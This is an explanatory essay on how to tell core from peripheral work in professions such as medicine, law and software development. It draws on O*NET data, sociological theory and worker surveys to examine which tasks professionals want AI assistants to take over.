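# Core and Peripheral Tasks in Professional Work, and Where AI Assistants Add Value

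## What counts as core work and what as peripheral work

Professional jobs combine core and peripheral work. Core work consists of the tasks that define a professional's expertise, such as diagnosing patients for a doctor or teaching for a teacher. Peripheral work is the routine work that surrounds these tasks (notes, records, scheduling, correspondence), which the professional must still do or delegate. A common claim is that AI assistants add value mainly by taking over peripheral work. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how one distinguishes the two, and there are at least three ways to do that.

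In one morning, a family doctor in the United States might examine a patient with a cough, decide what is probably wrong, explain it, order a chest X-ray, write a visit note, answer messages from patients at home, and enter the codes the practice will use to bill an insurer. She does much of this in the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts, notes, orders and messages. *Differences in Clinician Electronic Health Record Use* (2021), which covered 349 health systems, reported that the average family medicine clinician had 12.8 visits a day and spent about 128 minutes actively working in the record. Messages took 18 minutes a day, and 31 minutes of the record work fell after hours.

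Direct observation gives similar results. For *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* (2025), observers followed 23 clinicians through 211 visits at the Veterans Health Administration, the US public health system for former service members. The average in-person visit lasted 23.9 minutes, and the clinician spent 35% of it on the record, mostly writing notes and reading the chart. At 12.8 visits a day, that would come to about 107 minutes a day. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (2024) reports a much higher figure for primary care, 7.3 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. That measure scales record time to a full day of appointments and includes work on days without any, so it should be higher, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

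Each item in the doctor's morning is a task, a unit of work with its own output, such as a diagnosis, an order, or a finished note. Together they form a task bundle, the set of tasks that make up one job and are done by one person. Delegation means handing a task, or a step of it, to another person or an AI system while remaining responsible for the result. A doctor who has a nurse phone a patient with a test result has delegated the call but is still responsible for what the patient is told.

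Automation means AI does a task itself, and augmentation means AI helps a person do it. Which word fits depends on how narrowly the task is defined. An AI scribe, software that records a medical visit and drafts the note, automates the drafting. It only augments the larger task of producing the note, because the doctor still has to read and approve the draft.

### Importance to the occupation

The US Department of Labor classifies tasks as core or supplemental in O*NET, its database of occupations and their tasks. The database's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A task is core if at least 67% of job holders call it relevant and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0. All other labeled tasks are supplemental, including those that fewer than 67% find relevant but that are important to the people who do them.

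Many doctors would find the rule's result for family doctors odd, because record-keeping ranks level with diagnosis. O*NET's *Family Medicine Physicians* page lists twelve tasks, eleven of them core. Three share the top importance score of 100: prescribing and giving treatment; ordering and interpreting tests to diagnose patients; and collecting, recording and maintaining patient information. O*NET's *Hospitalists* page similarly lists writing discharge summaries as core, with a score of 93, slightly above referring patients to specialists.

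O*NET's rule sensibly avoids treating the visit note as peripheral simply because it is paperwork. The next clinician to see the patient relies on the note, and so does the original clinician six months later. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (2026) lists communication, continuity of care and legal compliance among the things that depend on precise documentation.

In other places the rule is cruder. For family doctors, training residents and students scores 54 for importance and is core, while preparing government and organizational reports scores 66 and is supplemental. If 54 is important enough for a core task, 66 must be too, so the reports must have failed on relevance because too few family doctors are involved in them. "Supplemental" here means uncommon, not unimportant or easy. A Virginia careers site built on an older O*NET release lists operating on patients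 as supplemental on its *Family Medicine Physicians* page, although surgery needs more training than nearly any other task there.

The rule also doesn't account for time, so a task that takes two hours a day can be in the same category as one that takes two minutes. O*NET's *Task Ratings* include how often people do each task, but frequency doesn't affect the core label.

The wording of the tasks also affects what counts as core. O*NET gives a single score to ordering tests, interpreting them and diagnosing, although choosing a test and clicking through the order form are very different activities. *Using a New Model of Electronic Health Record Training* (2021) separates the two. It classes order entry as clerical work, together with documentation, billing and coding, and puts such work at about half of the time primary care physicians spend in the record. Billing and patient messages, which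 no practice could do without, are not listed as separate tasks in O*NET's task list for family doctors. The closest entries are in a separate list of general work activities, where "documenting/recording information" scores 99 and "performing administrative activities" scores 48. Doctors probably see their work more like this, with the chart near the top and general administration well below.

### Expertise required

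A second approach sorts tasks by the expertise they require. The economists Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), define expertise as a worker's capability to perform specific tasks. They assume that a worker can do every task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. An occupation's expert tasks are its most specialized ones, presumably those that need the most training or certification. Its inexpert tasks are less specialized and include some that almost any adult could do, such as greeting customers. Because one person has to perform all the occupation's tasks that machines have not taken over, the hardest of these determines who can hold the job.

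By this standard, diagnosing a patient and choosing a test are expert work, but entering the order is not. The visit note includes both kinds of work. Recording what the patient reported takes attention and quick typing, but writing the assessment and plan, in which the doctor decides what is wrong and what to do about it, takes medical training. Choosing billing codes also takes training, but of a different kind, and a professional coder with no medical degree may well do it better than the doctor.

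Coding is core work for a coder but a chore for a doctor. Autor and Thompson account for this by defining a task as expert or inexpert relative to the expertise level of its occupation, so the same task can be expert in one job and supporting in another. Their main illustration compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two office jobs that computers transformed. Both involved a lot of routine work that programmers could turn into code. For accounting clerks, basic bookkeeping was the easier part of a job that also required problem-solving and specialized knowledge. For inventory clerks, compiling inventories and computing prices was the harder part, and computers left them mostly counting, stocking and weighing. Similar software therefore took peripheral work from one occupation and core work from the other, and pay and employment in the two moved in opposite directions.

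No single list of peripheral tasks can fit every profession. For example, writing down what other people say is a court reporter's whole job but a small part of a doctor's.

### Professional identity

People also have views about which work is properly theirs. In *Stress as Offense to Self*, the psychologists Semmer, Tschan and colleagues (2019) start from the idea that characteristic activities define a profession: "Teachers teach, doctors heal, and welders weld." Core work in this sense confirms a person's identity as a teacher, doctor or welder. The researchers call its opposite an illegitimate task, one that workers believe they should not have to do.

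Illegitimate tasks are either unnecessary or unreasonable. An unnecessary task is one that should not exist, such as copying data by hand between two computer systems that someone should have made compatible. An unreasonable task may be useful but is someone else's job. In an interview study by the same group, 159 people described 3,548 tasks and sub-tasks. They thought they should not have to do 64% of the subsidiary tasks and 10% of the core ones. Peripheral tasks were therefore much more likely to be unwanted, but people accepted more than a third of them.

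The same task can be core in one situation and peripheral in another. Semmer and colleagues describe nurses who were asked about a patient who kept calling for things like a cup of tea on an already stressful day. Many weren't bothered and saw it as part of the job, since looking after sick people helps them recover. When the patient was described as well enough to fetch the tea, the answer became "we are not a hotel here!" Members of the same profession also disagree about what their job includes. In *Exploring GP work in areas of high socioeconomic deprivation* (2021), some general practitioners refused requests such as letters for housing applications as outside their role, while others regarded this kind of advocacy as a key part of it.

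### The same tasks under all three tests

The table below applies each test to the family doctor's tasks. The importance column comes from O*NET. The other two columns use the definitions of Autor and Thompson and of Semmer and colleagues, and involve some judgement.

| Task | Importance, from O*NET | Expertise | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining and diagnosing | Core (100) | Expert | Core |
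| Explaining results and treatment | Core (99) | Expert | Core |
| Ordering tests | Core (100, in one line with diagnosing) | Expert to choose, inexpert to enter | Core to choose, peripheral to enter |
| Writing the visit note | Core (100) | Partly expert | Disputed |
| Answering messages | No separate line | Depends on the message | Depends on the message |
| Billing | No separate line | Expert for a coder, supporting for a doctor | Peripheral |

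The tests classify work in the consulting room the same way but give different results for desk work. The visit note is the hardest task to classify because it has the highest possible importance score and parts of it need a doctor's knowledge, yet a great many doctors call it a burden.

Part of the explanation is that people can dislike a task and still accept it as part of their job. In *The workday of hospital surgeons* (Holzer, Tschan and colleagues, 2019), 81 Swiss hospital surgeons kept diaries for up to five days and rated their tasks from 1 to 5 on how much they liked them and how legitimate they found them. Performing surgery averaged 4.25 for liking and 4.48 for legitimacy. Patient documentation, which took 85 minutes a day, averaged 2.96 for liking but 3.68 for legitimacy. General administration came last on both, at 2.63 and 3.12.

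Doctors often seem to object to the way work reaches them. In *Legitimacy of work tasks, psychosocial work environment, and time utilization* (2019), 27% of Swedish primary care physicians scored above the cut-off for unnecessary tasks. Anskär, Falk and Sverker (2022) give a figure of 8% for unreasonable tasks in *But there are so many referrals which are totally*. Physicians thus complained more often that the work need not exist than that it belonged to someone else. The 24 doctors and nurses whom Anskär and colleagues interviewed made similar complaints. They saw the record system as problematic but necessary, and objected to software that froze. Nurses also objected to entering the same diabetes data in two places. One physician rather liked administration, since much of it came from referrals and X-rays the physician had ordered.

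*A Preliminary Conceptual Framework of Clinical Documentation Burden* (2025), an American survey, fits this reading. Of the 61 health care providers surveyed, 44 agreed that the burden of documentation created a conflict between their values as caregivers and those of the health care system. Agreement correlated with finding the documentation tools badly integrated (0.43), and much more weakly with finding documentation irrelevant to care (0.15, not statistically significant). With 61 respondents these numbers are rough, but they give little support to the idea that doctors resent notes because they think notes are useless.

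### Peripheral tasks that are hard to hand over

Peripheral tasks are often hard to delegate. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel receipts. Most professionals who travel for work keep their receipts and file claims for reimbursement. This is a peripheral task, since no profession exists to manage receipts, yet the traveler cannot fully delegate it. A human or software assistant can read the amounts and fill in the form, but only the traveler knows what each expense was for, so the assistant still has to ask.

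An expert may keep doing a very easy task because they hold the information it requires, even though it doesn't require their skill. Autor and Thompson do not model why jobs combine hard and easy tasks, but they suggest that communication costs, or the need to be in a certain place at a certain time, make it more efficient to keep the tasks in one job.

The same problem is more serious in the doctor's paperwork. Someone listening to the visit can write down everything the doctor and patient said. But the doctor may have pressed on the patient's abdomen and felt nothing unusual, or considered appendicitis and dismissed it, without saying so. Those facts will appear in the note only if she says them aloud, types them herself, or notices that they are missing from the draft.

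## How professions and their members draw the line

Doctors delegated tasks to nurses, and nurses to aides, long before AI. Sociologists who studied these transfers concluded that professions partly decide for themselves which tasks are core, and that they can reclassify a task that hasn't changed. One view is that professions keep the tasks that need their skill, while another is that they keep whatever brings status and income and call the rest routine. Professionals are now deciding which tasks to give to software, and if the second view is right, their decisions are a poor guide to where AI is useful.

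### Dirty work

Everett Hughes, an American sociologist of the mid-twentieth century, saw occupations as bundles of tasks. *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing*, a thesis from the 1990s, sets out his theory in detail. Hughes thought some tasks are bundled together because they need similar skills, some because it is convenient for one person to do them, and some only because they seem to belong there. The tasks in a bundle differ in skill and prestige, and members may value a task far beyond its practical importance. They find other tasks degrading. Hughes called these "dirty work" and believed every occupation had some.

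Dirty work need not involve dirt, and work that does can carry great prestige. *The Social Drama of Daily Work* (Schneewind, 2024), a manual that applies Hughes's ideas to history, uses the example of a surgeon who handles blood all through an operation and thinks no less of herself for it, but would be deeply offended if asked to mop the same blood off the floor afterwards. Hughes's explanation was that surgeons had made handling blood part of a flattering picture of their role, which does not include mopping. Schneewind calls the surgeon's reaction "status pain", the feeling of being above a task.

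Mopping takes little skill, but skilled tasks can be dirty work too. The sociologist Raymond Gold interviewed 37 Chicago janitors in 1949 and 1950 and found that they hated handling garbage, but resented repairs just as deeply when tenants demanded them at all hours. Repairs were cleaner and took more skill, but being at the tenants' beck and call offended the janitors' independence.

Grading also takes knowledge of the subject, and university professors famously dislike it. Schneewind, a historian, attributes this partly to tedium. She also thinks grading damages professors' relations with their students because it exposes a power over them that professors would rather forget. Many professors therefore don't see grading as part of their calling, even though it requires their expertise.

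Outsiders are bad at guessing which tasks a group will find degrading. William Westley, who studied an army as a participant, once congratulated a company clerk on having a job out of the rain and mud, but the clerk had joined up to be a soldier and wanted to be out on maneuvers. A software firm could easily make the same mistake when it guesses from outside which tasks a profession's members want to lose.

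Occupations cope with dirty work by giving it a nicer name, hiding it, leaving it to less favored colleagues, or passing it to another occupation. Doctors, who like to think of themselves as healers, have left the discussion of fees to receptionists and financial staff in another part of the office. American pathologists in the mid-twentieth century left the opening and sewing up of bodies to assistants called dieners. Dieners often quit, and medical residents then had to do the work. The residents, who wouldn't eat lunch with the dieners, felt the work was so far beneath them that they fell badly behind with their cases.

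The illegitimate tasks that Semmer and colleagues study are the psychological counterpart of dirty work. Hughes was interested in what an occupation as a whole finds degrading, while the psychologists ask individual workers. Their questionnaire, the Bern Illegitimate Tasks Scale, asks how often people face such tasks, with four questions on unnecessary tasks and four on unreasonable ones. People who score high tend to report more resentment toward their employer, lower self-esteem, more burnout and more counterproductive behavior at work. Much of this evidence comes from people describing both their tasks and their feelings, and people who already resent their employer may well see more tasks as unfair.

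Unreasonable tasks, the ones that workers think belong to someone else, are close to what Hughes described. Delegation can solve the problem, at least for the person who delegates. Delegation helps less with unnecessary tasks. An AI system could spare nurses from entering data a second time, but the clinic would still be paying for work that nobody needs.

### Jurisdiction and professional purity

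The sociologist Andrew Abbott developed Hughes's ideas in *The System of Professions* (1988), a history of professions in England, France and the United States. His main concept is jurisdiction, a profession's claim to control a certain kind of problem. As *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing* explains, Abbott thought professions win and keep jurisdiction through abstract knowledge. A craft controls a technique, but a profession also has a body of theory that it can use to redefine its own problems and take over those of other groups.

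A profession can claim another group's work by describing the problem as one of its own, as when doctors treat heavy drinking as an illness instead of a moral failing. Abbott called this "reduction". A profession may also argue that since it handles the most serious cases of a problem, it should handle the mild ones too.

Professions make these claims to the public, in law and at work, and the boundary differs in each. Public images of a profession can last for decades. Legal definitions have to be precise, but Abbott thought they were almost arbitrary at the margins and bore little resemblance to people's daily work. At work, people settle who does what through custom and negotiation, and in an overworked organization the boundaries can disappear. People who work beside professionals pick up a practical version of their knowledge without learning the theory or getting a license.

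A legal boundary may therefore exclude people who could do some of the work. *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2023) mentions pharmacists, who have the right to dispense drugs, and pharmacy assistants, who may only manage supplies and deliveries under a pharmacist's direction. Pharmacists tend to ignore the assistants' ideas about good practice, and although some of those ideas are presumably bad, the boundary makes it hard to tell which.

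Abbott also tried to explain why some work within a profession has more prestige. He argued that professionals give the highest status to colleagues whose work is "pure", such as academics and consultants, meaning that it involves professional knowledge and little else. The public tends to admire practitioners who deal with clients. Successful members therefore tend to withdraw from the tasks on which the profession bases its public claim.

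Routine work, by contrast, goes to lower-ranking members or to people outside the profession. Abbott thought this was the most important division of labor in professional life. Once passed down, a task usually loses its professional standing, and sometimes the people who do it lose standing too. The exception is routine work that belongs to a career stage. Junior doctors can do a lot of "scut work", the menial jobs on a hospital ward, without lasting damage to their status, because everyone expects them to move on.

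The doctor's visit note is quite impure by Abbott's standard, since it mixes clinical reasoning with routine recording and also serves insurers and lawyers. This may be another reason so many doctors find it a burden.

The evidence for Abbott's theory is mixed. *Work and honor in the law* (2001) analyzed how Chicago lawyers ranked the prestige of different kinds of legal work. As Abbott predicted, the lawyers esteemed work that was free of non-legal considerations, but they also esteemed serving large, rich organizations and looked down on serving individuals, especially those with little wealth or power. Large organizations may bring harder legal problems, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. *Professional Impurities* goes further and argues that, of five sources of impurity (expertise, jurisdictions, clients, organizations and politics), some raise a professional's status and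 others lower it.

### Two cases of tasks changing hands

Hughes observed that in American nursing in the 1950s, doctors delegated tasks to nurses as medical technology developed, and nurses passed other tasks on to support workers. Nurses' techniques became more like those of doctors, and nurses spent more of their time supervising. Hughes thought dropping low-prestige tasks was part of how nursing became a profession.

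By the 1990s the movement had partly reversed. According to *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing*, nurses were trying to strengthen their profession by taking back tasks they had earlier passed down. It seems likely that nurses had changed their minds about what a nurse is, since the difficulty of the tasks can hardly explain both giving them up and taking them back.

The thesis also criticizes Hughes and Abbott for paying too little attention to gender. Men dominated medicine, while only 11.1% of nurses in England in 1993 were men, and the boundary between the two occupations reflected this. Such divisions can have little to do with skill. At a pickle factory that Schneewind describes from an account published in the early 1900s, the women had to scrub their floors on their hands and knees at the end of the week, while the men used a hose and brooms because the men's boss had refused to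 have any scrubbing.

The second case is document review in law firms. When one company buys another, for example, lawyers need to find any clause in the target's contracts that could cause trouble later. Junior lawyers used to do this by reading everything. One partner told Faulconbridge and colleagues about sitting in a meeting room with 100 boxes of documents and reading every word. Then firms bought programs such as Kira, which searches contracts for clauses that may be problematic or relevant. Junior lawyers no longer had to do the first search, but they were still the first to interpret what the software found.

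Auditing changed in much the same way. Junior accountants used to check spreadsheets row by row for transactions that met set criteria for being suspicious. A program called InFlo could do this faster and with larger samples, and such tools eventually made it possible to check every transaction. Some of the work therefore went to software and some to "technologists", who set up and run the software and may have no training in law or accounting.

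Technology made both of these transfers possible, and lower costs made them attractive, since firms could review more material in less time. Licensing limited how far the transfers went, because only certified professionals could deliver the firms' accounting and legal advice. A qualified person still had to approve the result and answer for it. Where software drafted routine contracts, lawyers moved from assembling the document to approving it. A firm can therefore hand over nearly all the reading without changing the professional's liability.

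### How professionals draw the line against AI

Between 2018 and 2020, Faulconbridge and colleagues studied accountants and lawyers at mid-sized firms in England with corporate clients, who had to decide how to describe their own jobs as AI software arrived. The researchers held 34 initial interviews, mostly at firms fairly advanced in using AI, reviewed 876 articles and reports, and then interviewed professionals in more depth.

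The professionals defended their position by accepting that software could do the early searching and sorting, while insisting more firmly that interpretation, judgement and advice belonged to them. An innovation manager at a law firm said of the work going to AI, "It's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer." A partner at a law firm described the professional judgement call as something "no machine can ever do".

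Calling the work admin is a little too convenient. Until recently, firms gave it to junior lawyers and accountants, and Faulconbridge and colleagues themselves count it among the core tasks that AI was changing. The work was no easier after Kira arrived, but lawyers no longer had to do it, so it became easy to say that it had never been real legal work. It had always been junior work, though, and partners presumably never thought highly of reading 100 boxes of contracts.

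The other half of the defense has become less convincing. One managing partner said that AI tools would review and summarize large amounts of data but didn't provide legal advice. This was a fair description of the tools his firm could buy then, but by the time the research appeared in 2023, the law firm Allen & Overy had adopted a chatbot that its lawyers used when preparing advice for clients.

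Firms also had a financial reason to concede routine work. An accounting partner expected compliance work to lose value and consulting to become worth far more. Other interviewees hoped to use the time they saved to sell more advice.

The accountants and lawyers agreed that judgement was the part to keep, but doctors are less united. *Same Threat, Different Futures*, presented in August 2026, draws on 72 in-depth interviews with physicians about which tasks they hope AI will take over and which they hope to keep doing. Some wanted to protect analytical work, such as diagnosis, and others wanted to protect providing care. They also disagreed about whether to do the protected work in person or oversee AI doing it, which makes four positions in all.

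| | Doctor does the work in person | Doctor oversees the technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Protects analytical work** | Augmentation: the doctor analyzes the case with help from AI | Verification: AI analyzes the case and the doctor checks the result |
| **Protects care of patients** | Connection: AI takes on analysis and the doctor cares for the patient in person | Dissemination: AI does the analysis on its own, under oversight, so that care reaches more people |

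The doctors who favor connection are the most surprising, because they would delegate diagnosis to have more time with patients. Diagnosis is core work under all three tests, and by Abbott's reasoning it should be among the last things a doctor gives up. These doctors would hand over much of the work that should impress their colleagues to do more of the work that the public admires. They and the doctors who favor augmentation would disagree about whether AI adds value mainly at the periphery, even with the same software and patients.

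Preferences among the four positions varied with the doctors' gender and where they trained. Women more strongly preferred doing the work themselves, while men leaned toward oversight. Doctors trained in the United States put more weight on controlling analysis, and those trained abroad were more drawn to providing care. The researchers note that higher-status groups leaned toward oversight. If overseeing AI becomes the new basis of status in medicine, existing inequalities could grow, but they could shrink if the profession comes to see human connection as its special contribution. With 72 people, these patterns are suggestive at best. The doctors were also describing a future they expected, and they may act differently when it arrives.

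Writers have had less time to speculate, because AI can already produce what they sell. *AI Rivalry as a Craft* (Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov, 2025) is based on interviews with 25 writing professionals in the United States between March and June 2024, including journalists, screenwriters, paralegals and marketing writers. They averaged about 17 years of experience and had known about generative AI for at least a year. The researchers deliberately chose people with different attitudes to it, so the interviews can't show how common each attitude is.

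One journalist kept a log for his editor that separated the articles he had written himself from those for which he had used AI. He worried that the editor, who couldn't see his prompts, would question whether the work was his. The log covered only what he considered "core" writing, such as investigations and features, and left out press releases and routine event coverage. He thus divided his job into core and peripheral tasks according to which work he wanted credit for.

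A brand writer at a marketing agency had less choice, because her employer told its writers to generate text with AI first and then edit it, to produce more. She found this demeaning and sometimes slipped in a couple of paragraphs of her own, though it took longer, because "it keeps my writer spirit alive". She saw writing the first draft, which her agency had chosen to automate, as a large part of being a writer.

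Others welcomed the help. A social media writer who also wrote scripts asked ChatGPT to suggest the main plot points of a story when he was stuck. He didn't use the suggestions directly, but he found it easier to write his own version when he had something to react to. He also asked for the short descriptions that search engines display, ten at a time, and combined the parts he liked.

Varanasi and colleagues found that writers who embraced AI mostly delegated tedious tasks to it, but sometimes also essential and hard ones. Those who resisted it put more effort into making their own labor visible. An immigration paralegal, for instance, began giving clients free tutorials that showed how much work goes into a petition.

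### Skill or status?

The best evidence that the line follows skill comes from the accountants and lawyers, who gave up tasks that the software of 2018 to 2020 did well and kept those it did badly. Lawyers showed little resistance to giving up document review, even though it gave junior lawyers plenty to do. If they had only wanted to defend their territory, they could have fought to keep it. Abstract knowledge is also real, since a person who has learned to search contracts for a certain clause can't necessarily advise a client on what to do about it.

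But skill doesn't explain why janitors resented skilled repairs, why nurses first dropped tasks and later reclaimed them, or why Chicago lawyers thought less of work for people without money. It also doesn't easily explain why the 72 physicians disagreed about which part of medicine to protect, since a diagnosis is no easier for a doctor who trained abroad.

The physicians are also a problem for the simplest form of the status view. If doctors cared only about their profession's standing, none would be willing to hand over diagnosis. Those who are willing seem to have a sincere view of what medicine is for, which differs from that of many colleagues. Some of the writers seem to be motivated in a similar way. Nobody pays the brand writer for her extra paragraphs, and her managers may not even notice them.

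Most likely, skill limits which tasks a profession can give up at a given time, and status, income and personal taste strongly influence the choices made within those limits. AI loosens the limits because software may now be able to do a task that only a trained person could do last year. Professionals will probably keep calling whatever they give up "admin". Their calling a task peripheral is fairly good evidence that they want to be rid of it, but much weaker evidence that AI would add more value there than in the work they want to keep.

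## What professionals want to hand to AI, and what they hand over

Since 2024, researchers have asked thousands of workers which of their tasks they would give to AI. Most want to hand over tasks they find tedious or pointless. Many also want AI's help with the work they care about most, as long as they keep the decisions, so the answers only partly fit the idea that people want to hand over peripheral work and keep core work. They also seem to hand over rather more in practice than they say they do.

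### Which tasks workers want automated

The broadest collection of such answers is WORKBank, a database that Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) describe in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated 844 computer-based tasks from O*NET. Each worker rated only familiar tasks from their own occupation. They first talked aloud about their work, then considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether losing it might threaten their job. Finally, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

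For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, the midpoint. Few averages were extreme, with about 7% at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less. Workers who gave a task at least a 3 chose reasons from a list, and 69.38% of these responses included freeing up time for high-value work. Repetitiveness and the chance of better quality each appeared in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%.

The 69% figure is weaker support for handing over peripheral tasks than it looks, because the researchers supplied the wording and "high-value work" is a more respectable reason than wanting an easier day. People give more varied answers when they can use their own words. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an AI interviewer ask 80,508 of its users in December 2025 what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted AI to handle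 routine tasks so that they could do more valuable work. Many others began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they talked about their lives outside work. For 11.1%, the main hope was more time for family, friends and leisure. Some of the WORKBank workers who ticked "high-value work" probably just wanted to finish work earlier, though the two sets of percentages aren't comparable because Anthropic's interviews covered life in general.

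WORKBank's respondents were slightly less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation they feared would put them out of work (−0.22). Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above the midpoint for desire to automate. One worker there wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious, but did not want it to create content.

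Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, repeated WORKBank's question with 202 American workers and 171 tasks. They also measured how pointless each task felt, using five statements adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing the task. The wish to automate a task was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in its pointlessness score. Workers' sense of purpose differed a lot between tasks in the same job. One nurse saw great purpose in ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests, but less in recording patients' information and vital signs.

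The nurse's answers fit the usual division between core and peripheral work, but some other answers don't. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents were among the tasks that felt most pointless, although each is close to the core of somebody's job. Ghia and colleagues point out that a task can feel pointless and still matter for compliance or accountability.

### What workers want and what AI can do

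Shao and colleagues also recruited 52 AI experts to judge how well the AI systems of early 2025 could do each task. They combined the experts' ratings with the workers' wishes to sort tasks into four zones:

| | AI could do the task well | AI could not yet do it well |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers wanted it automated** | Green Light: good candidates for automation | R&D Opportunity: worth developing AI for |
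| **Workers did not want it automated** | Red Light: automate with caution | Low Priority: little reason to pursue |

The tasks were spread widely over the four zones, and the correlation between workers' wishes and AI's capability was only 0.17, so workers' wish to hand over a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. AI has improved a great deal since the experts gave their ratings, so many tasks have presumably moved from the right column to the left, enlarging both the Red Light Zone and the Green Light Zone.

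AI may often be better at the parts of a job that people like than at the parts they would gladly give up. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same worker survey as Ghia and colleagues, but compared the ratings with an index of AI exposure derived from patents. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person. However, patents are a rough guide to what AI can do, and the researchers used language models to extend the ratings from 171 tasks to 10,131.

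### How much involvement workers want to keep

People may want AI to do most of a task without leaving it alone with the work. Shao and colleagues therefore introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- **H1:** AI does the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** The person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
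- **H4:** AI can't complete the task successfully without human input.
- **H5:** AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

The first two levels correspond to automation and the other three to augmentation. A higher level isn't always better, since some tasks don't benefit from having a person involved.

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations chose equal partnership most often. Only editors rated most of their tasks H5. The experts expected less need for people. They gave mainly H1 ratings to 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, and reserved H5 for aerospace engineers and mathematicians. The rating for mathematicians now looks odd given AI's recent results in mathematics. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter.

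Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as the level of involvement they want, but the question was how much collaboration the task would *need* for an effective result. A worker might choose H4 because they want to stay involved even if AI could do the task perfectly, or only because they expect AI to do it badly without help.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that separates how much work people want AI to do from how much control they want over it. 289 American adults with experience of AI each answered questions about nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), workplace tasks averaged 1.96, compared with a high of 2.40 for travel and a low of 1.51 for mental health support. Respondents wanted AI to take over the entire task in 11.1% of workplace cases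 and 25.3% of communication cases.

They would nevertheless pay more for AI at work than in any other area, with a median of $15 for one-time use, so a tool can be valuable to people who don't want it to do the whole job.

Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. One respondent, for example, wanted AI to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any of them. Only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did, so the evidence that people insist on the final say is weaker than the quotations suggest. Others may have wanted a veto without mentioning it, since the question was about how AI should do the task.

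### Help with core work

Software developers have used AI at work for longer than most professionals, and their wishes fit least well with the idea that AI belongs in peripheral tasks. In July 2025, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft for *AI Where It Matters* (2025). The developers rated tasks on value (how much the task matters), identity (how well it fits their interests and sense of who they are), accountability (how responsible they feel for the result) and demands (how much mental effort it takes). They also reported how open they were to AI support for each task and how often they used AI for it.

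The researchers grouped the 20 tasks by their ratings and found three clusters. The percentages below are the shares of developers who agreed that a task was valuable or fitted their identity.

| Cluster | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core work | Coding, system design, testing, debugging, code review, requirements, security, research, performance, learning | Coding: 98% value, 97% identity |
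| People and AI-building | Mentoring, building AI features into products | Mentoring: 69% value, 70% identity |
| Operations and coordination | Releases, monitoring, planning, code maintenance, setting up environments, documentation, customer support, talking to stakeholders | Documentation: 85% value, 31% identity |

"Core" here mostly means important and demanding. The core cluster includes security, even though only 52% of developers identified with it. Most developers consider documentation valuable but few see it as part of who they are, and the same is true of doctors and visit notes.

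Developers wanted AI for most tasks in the core cluster. They were less open to it in system design and requirements, largely because the AI tools of the time lacked the context and long-term vision these tasks need. In operations, they wanted much more help than they were getting with chores such as setting up environments and keeping documentation current. They mostly wanted to keep AI out of mentoring and conversations with clients, though some would let it summarize a meeting or draft an update.

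Choudhuri and colleagues then used regression to estimate how each quality related to openness and use, holding the other qualities and the developers' experience constant. An estimate of 0.12 means a rating one standard deviation higher went with 0.12 standard deviations more openness or use.

| Quality of the task | Openness to AI | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Identity | −0.09 | +0.15 |
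| Accountability | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Demands | +0.12 | +0.09 |

Developers were more open to AI, and used it more, when a task was important, difficult or likely to get them blamed if it went wrong, so they did not want to confine AI to unimportant work. All these effects were small. Prior experience with AI had a larger effect than any of these, with estimates of 0.19 for openness and 0.41 for use.

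Identity is the exception, because developers were less open to AI in work they identified with but used it more there. Choudhuri and colleagues explain this as people protecting their ownership of the work while using AI to improve their craft. A simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that people do more of the work they identify with and so have more chances to use AI on it.

The developers' comments show how someone can want help with core work without handing all of it over. They often divided a task into steps and would delegate only the dull ones, a split that also appears in the visit note. One wanted AI to write standard code and test cases "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Another refused to delegate the final review of code because "my approval puts my name on it".

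*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey at Microsoft, asked 484 developers in June and July 2024 how they had spent the past working week and how they would divide up an ideal one. Coding took about 11% of the actual week, designing systems about 6%, and communication and meetings 12%. In the ideal week, coding rose to about 20% and design to 15%. Developers whose actual week was closer to their ideal were more satisfied. The median correlation between the two weeks was 0.59 for the very satisfied and 0.10 for the very dissatisfied.

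Kumar and colleagues also asked which tasks the developers would most like to see automated. Of 242 written answers, 82 mentioned documentation, 66 setting up and maintaining development environments, 60 tests, and only 15 debugging. The question also asked how to minimize repetitive work, which must have steered people toward naming chores.

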